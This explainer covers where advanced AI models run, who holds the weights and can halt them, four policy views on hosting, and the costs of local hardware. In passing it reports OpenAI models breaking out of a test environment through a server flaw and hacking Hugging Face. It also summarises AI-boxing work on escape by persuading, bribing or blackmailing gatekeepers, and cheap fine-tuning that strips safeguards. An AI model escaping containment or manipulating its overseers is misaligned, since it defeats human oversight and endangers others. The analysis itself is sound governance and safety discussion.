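# Where advanced AI runs: cloud hosting, local hardware and dependence on an internet connection

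## Where an AI model physically runs

An advanced AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is software that runs on a physical machine. That machine may be in a data centre operated by the model's developer or a cloud company, in the server room of a bank or ministry, or on somebody's desk. Smaller models run inside phones, cars, drones and robots. The location affects who can read what users type, turn a customer away or switch the model off, and what happens when a network fails.

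Cloud AI runs on chips in physical buildings, and AI on a machine in the customer's own building can depend heavily on the internet. The usual contrasts between "cloud" and "local" AI, or between AI that needs the internet and AI that doesn't, are therefore misleading. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on a server at the customer's site but shuts down if the server loses its internet connection for more than 30 minutes, according to Google Cloud's product documentation page *How it works*. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google also sells Gemini for air-gapped sites, which have no link to any outside network. Both versions are "local", but they differ in who controls the machine and what it must stay connected to.

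### Weights, training and inference

Most current models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units with connections between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a "weight" as the strength of one connection. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

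Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, keeps these files in an ordinary folder. An example in Ollama's *FAQ* shows a model with 70 billion weights using 42 gigabytes of memory. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, which normally leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

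Some developers publish the weights file, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it and let customers send requests through an API, an interface that passes text between the customer's software and the model. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The parts of a system can be in different places, with the chat window on a phone in Lagos and the weights in a data centre in Iowa.

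In late 2026, most people still use the strongest models over a network, with the models running in data centres. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, described this as the usual pattern while also reporting a move towards local hardware. The main alternative is to download an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. Less commonly, vendors supply closed models for installation on customers' own premises.

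### One request, sent to a data centre

Suppose that someone pastes a contract into a chat app and asks for a summary. The app encrypts the text and sends it over the internet to the provider. There it typically meets a gateway, a program that stands between users and a pool of model servers. *Lodestar* (2026), a paper on how to route such requests, describes the steps. The gateway splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. It then checks which servers already hold stored results for the opening stretch of the same text, picks a server and forwards the request. (Many requests open with the same long instructions from the app's maker, so reusing stored results saves a good deal of work.)

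In the first phase, called prefill, the chosen server runs all the contract's tokens through the neural network at once and stores the intermediate results so that it does not have to recalculate them later. In the next phase, called decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on everything before it.

Modern servers run tokens from several users' requests through the network in a single pass to keep the chips busy, according to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026). When one answer is complete, its request leaves the batch and a waiting one can enter at the next step. The contract therefore shares the chips with other users' requests, such as homework questions or computer code. Finally, the server turns the output tokens back into text and sends it to the user's screen.

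A provider can add steps before or after the model runs, such as checking the customer's account, blocking harmful requests or answers, or keeping a log. Encryption in transit protects the contract from eavesdroppers on the network, but in an ordinary service the provider's machines must decrypt it before the model can process it.

The building where a model runs need not belong to its developer. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic said it serves its model Claude through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

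### The same request with the network off

Now suppose the same person opens the contract in LM Studio, a program for running open-weight models, on a laptop with the Wi-Fi turned off. If the model's weights are already on the disk, chatting, asking questions about documents and serving the model to other programs all work without an internet connection, according to LM Studio's *Offline Operation*.

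The laptop loads the weights into memory, splits the contract into tokens, and goes through prefill and decoding as the data centre did. There is no gateway and no crowd of other users; Ollama, for one, processes a single request at a time for each model unless the user changes the setting. The contract stays on the laptop. No outside company can log the request, filter it or refuse it. (Whether the laptop has enough memory and speed for a good answer is another matter.)

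Without an internet connection, the user cannot search the online catalogue, download another model, or update the app and the engine that runs the models. The model already on the disk still works as before.

Other software may work almost the same way with a local model as with a hosted one. LM Studio can accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API and return answers in a similar format, without any data leaving the machine. A program written for a hosted model can often switch to a local one by changing little more than the address it sends requests to, so the presence of an API is weak evidence of where the model runs.

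### Three connections

To ask whether an AI "needs the internet" is to run together three links that can exist or fail separately.

The user connection links a user to the model. If a traveller loses phone signal halfway through a question to ChatGPT, that connection fails, but the model keeps running and answering other users.

The data connection lets the model get outside information, as when a chatbot looks up this morning's train times. If it fails, the user can still get answers, but they are based on what the model learned in training and what the user has supplied.

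The control connection lets someone monitor, update, license or halt the model. Google's on-site version of Gemini has an unusually visible one. The customer buys a server to Google's specification, with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and Gemini runs on it inside protected virtual machines. The server must continually send Google cryptographic proof of what software it is running, a procedure called attestation. If the exchange stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. Staff in the building cannot use the model during that time, even if their user connection, which runs over the local network, still works.

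According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, this air-gapped cloud system needs no connection to Google Cloud. Staff download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and compare a checksum, a short code computed from the files, to confirm that nothing changed on the way. Users inside can reach the services over the internal network, but Google has no connection through which to stop them.

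A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides evidence that a frontier developer can be shut out of its own models. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are in place on national security systems. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the models or shut them down. It also cannot patch them like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving it for use.

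A model with no control connection to its developer can still be controlled by someone else. In *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, Phillips (2026) announced that customers could run large models on their own hardware with no connection to Microsoft's cloud. In the connected version, the management software runs in Microsoft's cloud and connects to the customer's site. In the disconnected version, it runs on a machine at the site, so the customer is the one who can set policy and stop the model.

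A model running on a laptop can use the internet without outside supervision, so being online is poor evidence that anyone is supervising a model. LM Studio, for example, lets a local model use MCP servers, which are programs that link a model to outside tools and sources of information through a common standard. With a web search tool attached, the model can draw on pages published a minute ago. The search company receives the queries, but neither it nor the model's developer can see the rest of the conversation or halt the model.

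### Who holds the weights, sees the requests and can halt the model

The table sets out the usual position in each arrangement. Contracts and settings can change several of the entries.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can halt the model | Connections it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer, on machines it owns or hires | The developer | The developer, and the owner of any hired machines | User connection over the internet; the developer has control because it runs the service |
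| Developer's model sold by a cloud company | The cloud company, in a copy from the developer | The cloud company; the developer if the terms require it | The cloud company | User connection over the internet |
| Rented cloud servers | The customer, on the cloud company's chips | The customer; the cloud company sees mainly chip use and traffic volume | The customer, or the cloud company by ending the rental | User connection to the rented servers |
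| Customer's own servers | The customer; for some closed models, a protected copy on the customer's machine | The customer | The customer, and the developer if it keeps a control connection | Local user connection; a control connection if the licence demands one |
| Air-gapped government cloud | The agency or its contractor | The agency and whoever runs the cloud for it | The agency or its contractor | Internal user connection only; staff carry updates in |
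| Personal computer | The user | The user | The user | None after the download |
| Edge device (phone, car, drone, robot) | The device itself, in a copy that its maker or owner installed | The owner, and the maker if the device reports back | Whoever has the device in hand, and the maker if it keeps a control connection | None for the model itself |
| Mixed local and cloud | The device has a small model, the provider a large one | The provider sees only what leaves the device | Each party halts its own part | User connection over the internet for tasks that leave the device |

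How much a hosting company can see of a customer's activity depends on the service it provides. A firm that rents bare servers in a data centre and runs its own model on them reveals little to the data centre's operator. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) says the operator can observe the number and type of chips, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic passes through. Machines that serve a model to customers need constant traffic, while machines that train one typically read their data from local storage. The operator can therefore make a fair guess that a customer is running a model for the public, without learning what the public asks it.

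If the same firm instead buys access to a finished model through the cloud company's own service, its text passes through software that the cloud company operates. Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, works this way. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into accounts that only AWS controls, so the developer has no access to customers' prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

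The cloud provider's terms can change that separation regardless of where the chips are. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* limited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Bedrock to customers who agreed to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, with retention for up to 30 days. The later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which cover Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, keep the 30-day period but end the sharing with Anthropic. AWS instead stores all the traffic itself, scans it for abuse and may have its own staff review what the scan flags. Some eligible business customers are exempt from the storage until the end of 2026. AWS may also suspend a customer who breaks the rules or ignores its questions.

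### Mixed local and cloud systems

Many products now use a mixed system, also called hybrid inference, which runs a small model on the device for routine or private tasks and sends harder ones to a large model in a data centre. Mitchell reports that the chipmaker Intel and the AI search company Perplexity promoted this design at the Computex trade fair in Taipei in 2026, and that Apple builds it into its operating systems.

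The case for running models locally rests largely on agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that reads mail, searches files and drafts documents all day makes far more calls to a model than a person who asks a chatbot a few questions. If each call goes to a data centre, costs rise and a great deal of private material leaves the device. Mitchell points out that local processing shifts the cost to hardware, energy and maintenance rather than eliminating it. He also notes that Intel has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells processors for personal computers.

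A system that mixes local and hosted models needs a rule for which tasks leave the device, and whoever writes that rule has a power that older arrangements did not create. Apple's operating system determines where each task is processed, and customers do not choose a model for each one. Mitchell thinks the company that controls the interface may also end up controlling this decision. A user could then have a capable local model and still not know whether a particular sentence stayed on the machine. Ollama, which offers local and hosted models in one program, lets the user decide. A single setting turns off both its hosted models and its web search.

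## Four views on where advanced AI should run

People who disagree about where advanced AI should run mostly agree about how each arrangement works. A company that hosts a model can read requests and refuse customers, but it loses both powers once it publishes the weights. The disagreement is over whether anyone should have these powers, how long they will last, and whether the main danger comes from malicious users, from the companies and governments that run AI, or from AI systems themselves.

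Four positions recur in the debate:

- Developers should keep the strongest models in data centres, where a host can supervise their use.
- People, firms and countries should run AI on machines they control.
- Developers should keep the most capable systems off the internet.
- Capable AI will spread to ordinary hardware whatever anyone prefers, so governments should regulate something other than its location.

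Some people and companies hold more than one of these views. OpenAI sells access to hosted models and has also cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. At least one advocate of open-weight models also wants controls inside the chips that run them.

### Host it centrally

An AI model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use the tool without giving them the file. Under "structured access", the developer limits what users can do with a model and prevents them from getting round those limits by altering the model or making their own version. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

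Shevlane argues that publishing a model while holding back its dangerous parts does not work, because a model is "how to" information. The owner of a medical record can reveal one fact and keep another private, but anyone who knows enough to use a model well also knows enough to misuse it. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text, but users who found substitute code online could run it anyway. A developer also cannot take back a published file or stop the people who have it from passing it on.

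Hosting a model gives its developer more ways to control how people use it. To prevent people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, but this would make the model somewhat less useful to others. A developer that hosts the model could instead leave it unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-3, an early language model that it offered through an API. It treated some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive uses case by case. Because users did not possess the machines that ran the model, OpenAI could watch for violations, block violators and change the rules later.

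Shevlane also considered ways for a developer to keep some control over a copy on a user's own machine. The software could demand a licence key, or the model could perform well only with a secret key kept in protected hardware. Shevlane called this "an uphill struggle", because the developer cannot monitor use and a determined attacker may recover the model. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy anyway because they cannot count on a strong internet connection. Google's on-site version of Gemini, which requires a link to Google, is a later commercial attempt to keep this kind of control.

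Structured access lets developers supervise users. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers, the companies that own large data centres and supply computing power to AI developers, help supervise the developers. Governments have begun to write rules for advanced AI, but they often have to rely on developers' own claims that they comply. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) or serving it to large numbers of people takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies own that many. Compute providers already bill their customers and measure their usage, and they can cut off a customer's access. Heim and colleagues conclude that governments should legally require these providers to help enforce AI rules, much as banks must verify identities and act against illicit payments.

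They set out four roles for these companies:

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect buildings, machines and networks | Help prevent thieves from copying a model's weights |
| Record keeper | Keep high-level records of who used how much computing power | Help investigators trace a harmful system to the people who built it |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and compare their reports with what the machines did | Check a claim to have trained several small models rather than one large one |
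| Enforcer | Limit or refuse computing power to customers who break the rules | Disable an AI system that spreads itself like a computer worm |

Compute providers suit this work partly because there are few of them, and one provider usually serves several AI companies. Providers can identify the few customers that matter by how much computing power they use, so the scheme can leave individuals and small businesses alone. Heim and colleagues also consider supervised renting more precise and adaptable than measures such as a ban on chip exports.

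They rate some of these jobs as much easier than others. Providers already cut off customers' accounts, and could probably recognise a very large training run from data they collect for other reasons. But in 2024 a provider could not pick out one model and judge its behaviour without looking at the customer's code or data, so one that respected its customers' confidentiality could not have spotted the worm in the table by itself.

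The scheme also faces two political difficulties. First, AI companies could move their work to countries with laxer rules, so many governments would have to adopt it. Second, much of the most advanced development takes place at companies that own their data centres, or at those companies' close partners. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's in-house computing, but the company would then be checking itself and, if it broke the rules, cutting off its own access.

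### Run it on machines users control

The case for local control is that users should hold the model's weights themselves, so that no outsider can control their access or see their data. A host that can stop a spammer can also read a law firm's documents, raise its prices or withdraw a model that a hospital relies on. A government with authority over the host may be able to order it to do any of these things.

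The simplest reason to run AI on local hardware is privacy, since a document that never leaves the building cannot leak from another company's server. A local model also keeps working when the network fails, the supplier goes bankrupt or a licence lapses. A third reason is competition, because a company that can download a rival model and run it on its own hardware is harder to overcharge.

For countries, much of the argument is about dependence. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most governments cannot train a frontier model and lack the chips to run one, so they typically choose between limited models on ordinary servers and sending their data to an outside company's API. He cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent to anyone) in only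 39 countries. Of the regions that offered the graphics chips used for AI, China and the United States together had 49 and the rest of the world had 52.

These countries can avoid the problem by using open-weight models, which somebody else has already paid to train. A government can download a smaller model, run it on the hardware it has and adapt it to local needs. Gomes's main example is DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 while under severe restrictions on the chips it could import. The company claimed that R1 rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of their cost.

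Gomes argues that ownership is still necessary, even though hosted models are getting cheaper very quickly. A country that rents a cheap model still sends its data through a foreign company, and does not gain the ability to train a model or fit one to its own language and institutions. He therefore treats chips, data centres and energy as the first requirement for a country that wants to train its own models. Without them, investment in skills and a national AI strategy will not be enough.

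A country can run AI on national infrastructure without giving its citizens personal control over it. A ministry that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre no longer depends on foreign suppliers. But if citizens can use the model only through the ministry, they are in the same position as any other customer of a hosted service, with the state as the host.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for others to download, was the best-known industry advocate of openness in 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had stopped the activity and was investigating it with its own open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue,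 said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, and the episode supports him only in part. It shows that a company can defend itself using AI that it runs itself, but not that a hosted model would have done worse. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models through a "trusted access" programme. This gave a defender broad access without publishing the weights, which is close to what Shevlane had in mind.

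The deepest worry behind this view is that central hosting concentrates power. Shevlane anticipated this worry and argued that people who download a model can use it freely but gain no say over how anyone else uses it. If the aim is collective control, governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access that hosts must follow, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. A freely available tool also does not necessarily help weak people most. For example, wider sales of handcuffs would mostly help the police, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

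That reply is strongest within a country whose government is willing to regulate hosts. It is weaker across borders, since a Brazilian ministry has no say in the rules an American regulator writes for an American cloud company. Shevlane's remedy also requires an outside body with authority over the host, and until one exists, the host makes the decision.

Gomes adds a more practical argument, that restrictions push activity out of sight. If governments restrict open-weight models and offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western regulation. His evidence includes a smuggling network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's restricted AI chips in about eight months. He also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected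 or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. Both cases suggest that some people evade bans, but neither involved a ban on open weights or shows how much activity a ban prevents, so they don't establish how large the effect would be.

The main objection to publishing weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Gomes accepts that anyone free to adapt a model is also free to strip its safeguards, but he answers that hosted models share the weakness. Qi and colleagues (2024) weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own API, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. This is a fair point about any host that sells fine-tuning without checking what customers do with it. Still, a host can inspect the examples, refuse the job or delete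 the resulting model, and the publisher of an open-weight model can do none of these.

### Keep the most capable systems off the internet

While the first two groups worry about the people who use or control AI, a third worries about what an AI system might do by itself. A very capable system could have aims that its makers did not intend, and they might not find out in time. It would need a way out of its own machine to do harm elsewhere, and the internet is the widest one. This group therefore thinks its makers should keep it on isolated hardware, at least until they have good evidence that it is safe.

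Writers on AI risk call this "boxing", and many discuss it mainly to point out its limits. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) recounts how the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the basic difficulty in 1993. He argued that an AI that thought millions of times faster than its captors could give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it from confinement using only conversation. He was disputing a proposal to seal an AI in hardware with a single channel, through which it could communicate only with its programmers. Yudkowsky played the AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper deciding whether to release it. The volunteer could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking for at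 least two hours. Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July both released him, although Yudkowsky had promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if he failed.

Yudkowsky refused to say how he did it, and the rules he then wrote for future tests keep the conversations secret. They also forbid the person playing the AI to offer real money or win by a verbal trick. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One person persuaded two others, with little at stake, and nobody else can examine the arguments. Each gatekeeper could open the box alone. A laboratory could require several people to agree, and Yudkowsky suggested that others try this variation.

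Later work restricted the boxed AI further. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, studied an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Even this design raised considerable difficulties. Bostrom's 2014 version would restrict the oracle to answering true or false.

An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong returned to this problem in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which supposes that the box is physically perfect. The AI could still manipulate, bribe or blackmail the people who read its answers, or give advice that eventually led to its release. As a worst case, the paper assumes that at least one of the answers available to the oracle would free it, then proposes two ways to get useful answers from it safely. On this account, an AI disconnected from the internet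 could still escape by influencing the people who read its answers.

Today's calls for isolation come more from computer security than from this literature, and some have a different purpose. OpenAI has proposed that AI systems should be able to run offline, away from untrusted networks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. This is meant to protect the AI from attackers by giving them fewer ways in and preventing them from taking data out, whereas the older proposals used isolation to protect people from the AI. In the same plans, OpenAI mentions remote-controlled "kill switches", which would need a control connection even on a machine with no data connection.

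The attack on Hugging Face made the older purpose urgent as well. The test environment was meant to be isolated, but the models found an unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages, and reached the internet through it. In response, OpenAI paused some of its research and separated the riskier parts from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls that should hold even if a model breaks through one of them. The company also admits that the work has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

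In October OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now use a stored version of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

OpenAI is therefore the clearest current example of a company that acts on this view, though its restrictions cover only training and risky research. OpenAI can still sell a finished model over the internet and let it search the web. A strict reading of the older argument would keep the most capable systems isolated after training too, since releasing a dangerous system does not make it safe. The usual answer, which depends on how good the tests are, is that developers isolate a model while they are still finding out what it can do and connect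 it once they have tested it.

### Location will not hold, so govern something else

All three proposals assume that somebody can decide where the strongest AI runs. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) doubt that this will remain true. They argue that extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, so models built on small budgets will approach the performance of the best. If they are right, access to strong AI could become as common as owning a computer.

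Rules that apply only to the largest systems would then miss most of the capable ones. The European Union singles out models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the United States has used a threshold of 10^26. US export controls restrict the chips needed for work on that scale. Gundlach and colleagues think limiting computing power may not be enough to stop strong AI from becoming ubiquitous. Governments would have to drastically expand their capacity for monitoring and safeguards, or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

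Central hosting can still be useful in the meantime. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period in which large organisations are well ahead of everyone else. During this period, regulators can focus on a few targets, and trusted organisations can learn how powerful models behave and design safety procedures before such models are widespread. They suggest that a safety-minded organisation might do good by investing heavily, because a longer lead would leave more time for research. But the same lead would let a small group accumulate power, which is what advocates of local control fear.

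When the window closes, Gundlach and colleagues expect many people to benefit and power to spread to individuals. They also worry that individuals could get help with dangerous tasks such as designing biological weapons. They are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models that learn from their own synthetic data rather than by imitating human text. This uncertainty matters more as developers rely more on such methods.

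Their suggested targets have problems too. A government would have to control what researchers tell each other to regulate algorithms and research breakthroughs. Shevlane's points about published models also apply at least as strongly to published ideas. Nobody can withdraw an idea once it is published, and the same idea can be used for good or harm.

Gomes favours open weights but wants controls on their use, which he would build into the chips. Weights could circulate freely, while the chips could, for example, record large training runs or limit the computing power available to software whose identity could not be verified. He wants an international body to oversee this, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. His proposal also includes safety tests before release, rules for institutions and legal liability, because he thinks no single safeguard covers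 every threat.

He also partly agrees with the supporters of central hosting. Besides a simple ban and his own proposal, he considers restricting open weights while subsidising access to monitored cloud services. He thinks this would let auditors see a larger share of activity than a ban would, though people set on avoiding oversight would still go elsewhere.

The two versions of this fourth view are hard to reconcile. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that modest hardware will be enough, people could run strong models on chips without built-in controls, including the very large number already in use. Gomes acknowledges this problem of old hardware and the risk to civil liberties. He also has to address the concern about concentration of power, since whoever can set limits in the world's chips has at least as much power as a cloud company.

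### The factual questions between them

The four views disagree partly about values, such as how much privacy people should give up to make misuse harder, and evidence will not settle that disagreement. But each view also relies on claims about how the technology works and what it costs, which people can check.

- What can local hardware run? Central hosting can keep a dangerous ability under supervision only while that ability needs a large data centre. If a good desktop computer is enough, local control becomes much more attractive and also much harder to prevent.
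- What can hosts see? Heim and colleagues need providers to recognise dangerous work without reading everything their customers do. If that is impossible, customers must choose between weak supervision and a serious loss of privacy.
- Does shutdown work? A host can turn off the copies on its own machines. This protects the public only if no other copy can take over, and it harms customers who have nothing else to use.
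- What do outages cost? The argument from continuity is strong if failures are frequent or disastrous, and weak if a few hours without a hosted model are an annoyance. A local machine can also break down, with fewer engineers to fix it.
- What does live data add? Isolation is cheap if a stored copy of the web is nearly as useful as the real thing. For a system that has to follow the news or deal with other computers, it may remove most of the value.
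- Are chip controls feasible? They would have to resist owners with years of physical access to the hardware, and reach enough of the world's chips to matter. Otherwise open weights come with no technical limit on their use, and the choice is again between trusting hosts and trusting users.

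## Can a general AI run outside a large data centre?

A general-purpose AI model can already run on a single gaming graphics card, and some of the strongest open-weight models can run on one office server. But a gaming card cannot run the best current models, and neither a card nor an office server can run thousands of copies at once, as some of the most striking results of 2026 required. These gaps are part of the case for central hosting, and estimates of their size range from a few months to years.

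### Fitting the weights into memory

A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the processor. (Engineers also call weights "parameters", and the "27B" in a model's name stands for 27 billion of them.) The space they need is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Published models often use 16 bits for each weight. At that size, a model with 32 billion weights needs 64 GB, twice the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits, the same model needs 16 GB and fits on the card. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, about the memory of sixteen such cards.

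Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because they include scaling factors and often keep some weights at higher precision. Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, should need 13.5 GB at 4 bits. It actually needs around 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

The card also needs room for the intermediate results that the model stores during prefill and decoding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the memory required in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). A 27-billion-weight model needs about 13.6 GB for its weights, 6.6 GB for the intermediate results from 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 GB for software, which nearly fills a 24 GB card. By the same calculation, a 32 GB card can hold a model with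 up to about 40 billion weights.

Long inputs and long answers shrink that limit. Epoch AI says that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output, and that the notes then grow to 15 GB. A 32 GB card would then have room for only about 25 billion weights. Newer models depend on techniques that shrink the notes. Qwen3.8 27B accepts up to 262,144 tokens, which would need more than 200 GB at Epoch AI's rate. Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, judged that a 24 GB card works for this model, 32 GB is comfortable and 48 GB avoids most compromises.

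Quantising below 4 bits saves more memory but does less predictable damage. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tried a version of Qwen3.8 27B that stores each weight as one of three values, in a 7.2 GB file. This version generated text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, but its score on a small test of routing requests fell from 19 out of 47 to 12, and the whole loss was in one field of the answer. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, described a similar problem at a small software business, where local Qwen models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly or made things up, mostly when quantised to fit a consumer card.

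### How fast one user gets an answer

To write each token, the chip must read from memory every weight that the token uses. For a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so there is a rough ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second. Generating each token with Qwen3.8 27B requires reading 17 GB, so the card can produce at most about 106 tokens a second. Apple's M4 Max, a chip for laptops and small desktops, reads up to 546 GB a second, which limits it to about 32 tokens a second.

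Cheaper machines are slower still. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports that a $4,000 Corsair desktop was the fastest machine tested for one user, at 19.8 tokens a second. That is roughly 15 words a second, which is faster than people read but slow for an agent that has to write a hundred thousand tokens to finish a task.

Some models can exceed the ceiling by predicting several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass through the weights. Qwen3.8 27B can do this, but Tom's Hardware found that some software could not fit the feature into the available memory.

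A bigger gain comes from using only part of the model at a time. A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It must still hold all the weights in memory, since the next token may need different experts, but it reads far fewer of them at each step.

The figures in the table come from both formulas, with exactly 4 bits per weight and memory that reads 1.8 terabytes a second. The speeds for the two largest models assume a machine with enough memory of that speed to hold them, which is more than a gaming card has.

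| Model | Weights stored | Weights used per token | Memory needed | Speed ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 16 GB | 112 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (mixture of experts) | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 15 GB | 1,090 |
| GLM 5.2 (mixture of experts) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 90 |
| Dense, 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 3.6 |

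Actual gains are smaller than these ceilings suggest. InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060* found that Qwen3-Coder-30B generated text only about five times as fast as a dense 27B model, although it uses about an eighth as many weights per token. The two models tied on one coding test.

The mixture-of-experts design makes it practical to run very large models outside a data centre. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can run on a DGX Station, Nvidia's deskside workstation, or on a server with eight professional graphics cards. A bank, a ministry or a well-funded criminal group could own such a machine, but few households would.

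### What an answer costs

Even without better chips, data centres have an advantage because a server can handle many users' requests together. Each time it reads the 17 GB of weights, it produces a token for every one of those requests. It can keep adding users until it runs out of computing capacity or memory for their separate notes. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, found that serving 64 requests together on cloud chips gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as serving them one at a time.

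Desktops also produce more output when they handle several requests at once. In tests that Voltgrid News reports, an ASUS machine running eight requests at once produced 40 tokens a second in total, but only 5 for each request. A person working alone seldom has eight requests to run.

Data-centre chips are also more efficient when they handle only one request at a time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models this way on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, and Apple's M4 Max, a personal-computer chip. The B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt. Its advantage per unit of energy was larger, at 1.6 to 2.3 times, because it finished sooner.

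Whether a local machine saves money depends heavily on how its owner uses it. *Qwen3.8 27B*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a hosted price of $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. If the $4,000 Corsair desktop generated text day and night for a year, it would produce about 620 million tokens, which a host would sell for less than $1,900. At that rate, the machine would take more than two years to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

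The calculation is different for agents, because a host also charges for what the model reads, and an agent typically sends the growing record of its work back to the model at each step. Artificial Analysis reports that one of its test tasks costs an average of $3.53 with this model. Its figures for time and speed imply that the model writes about 110,000 tokens per task, which cost only 33 cents. Most of the remaining $3.20 is the charge for reading. A local machine can keep the record in memory and avoid most of this repeated reading.

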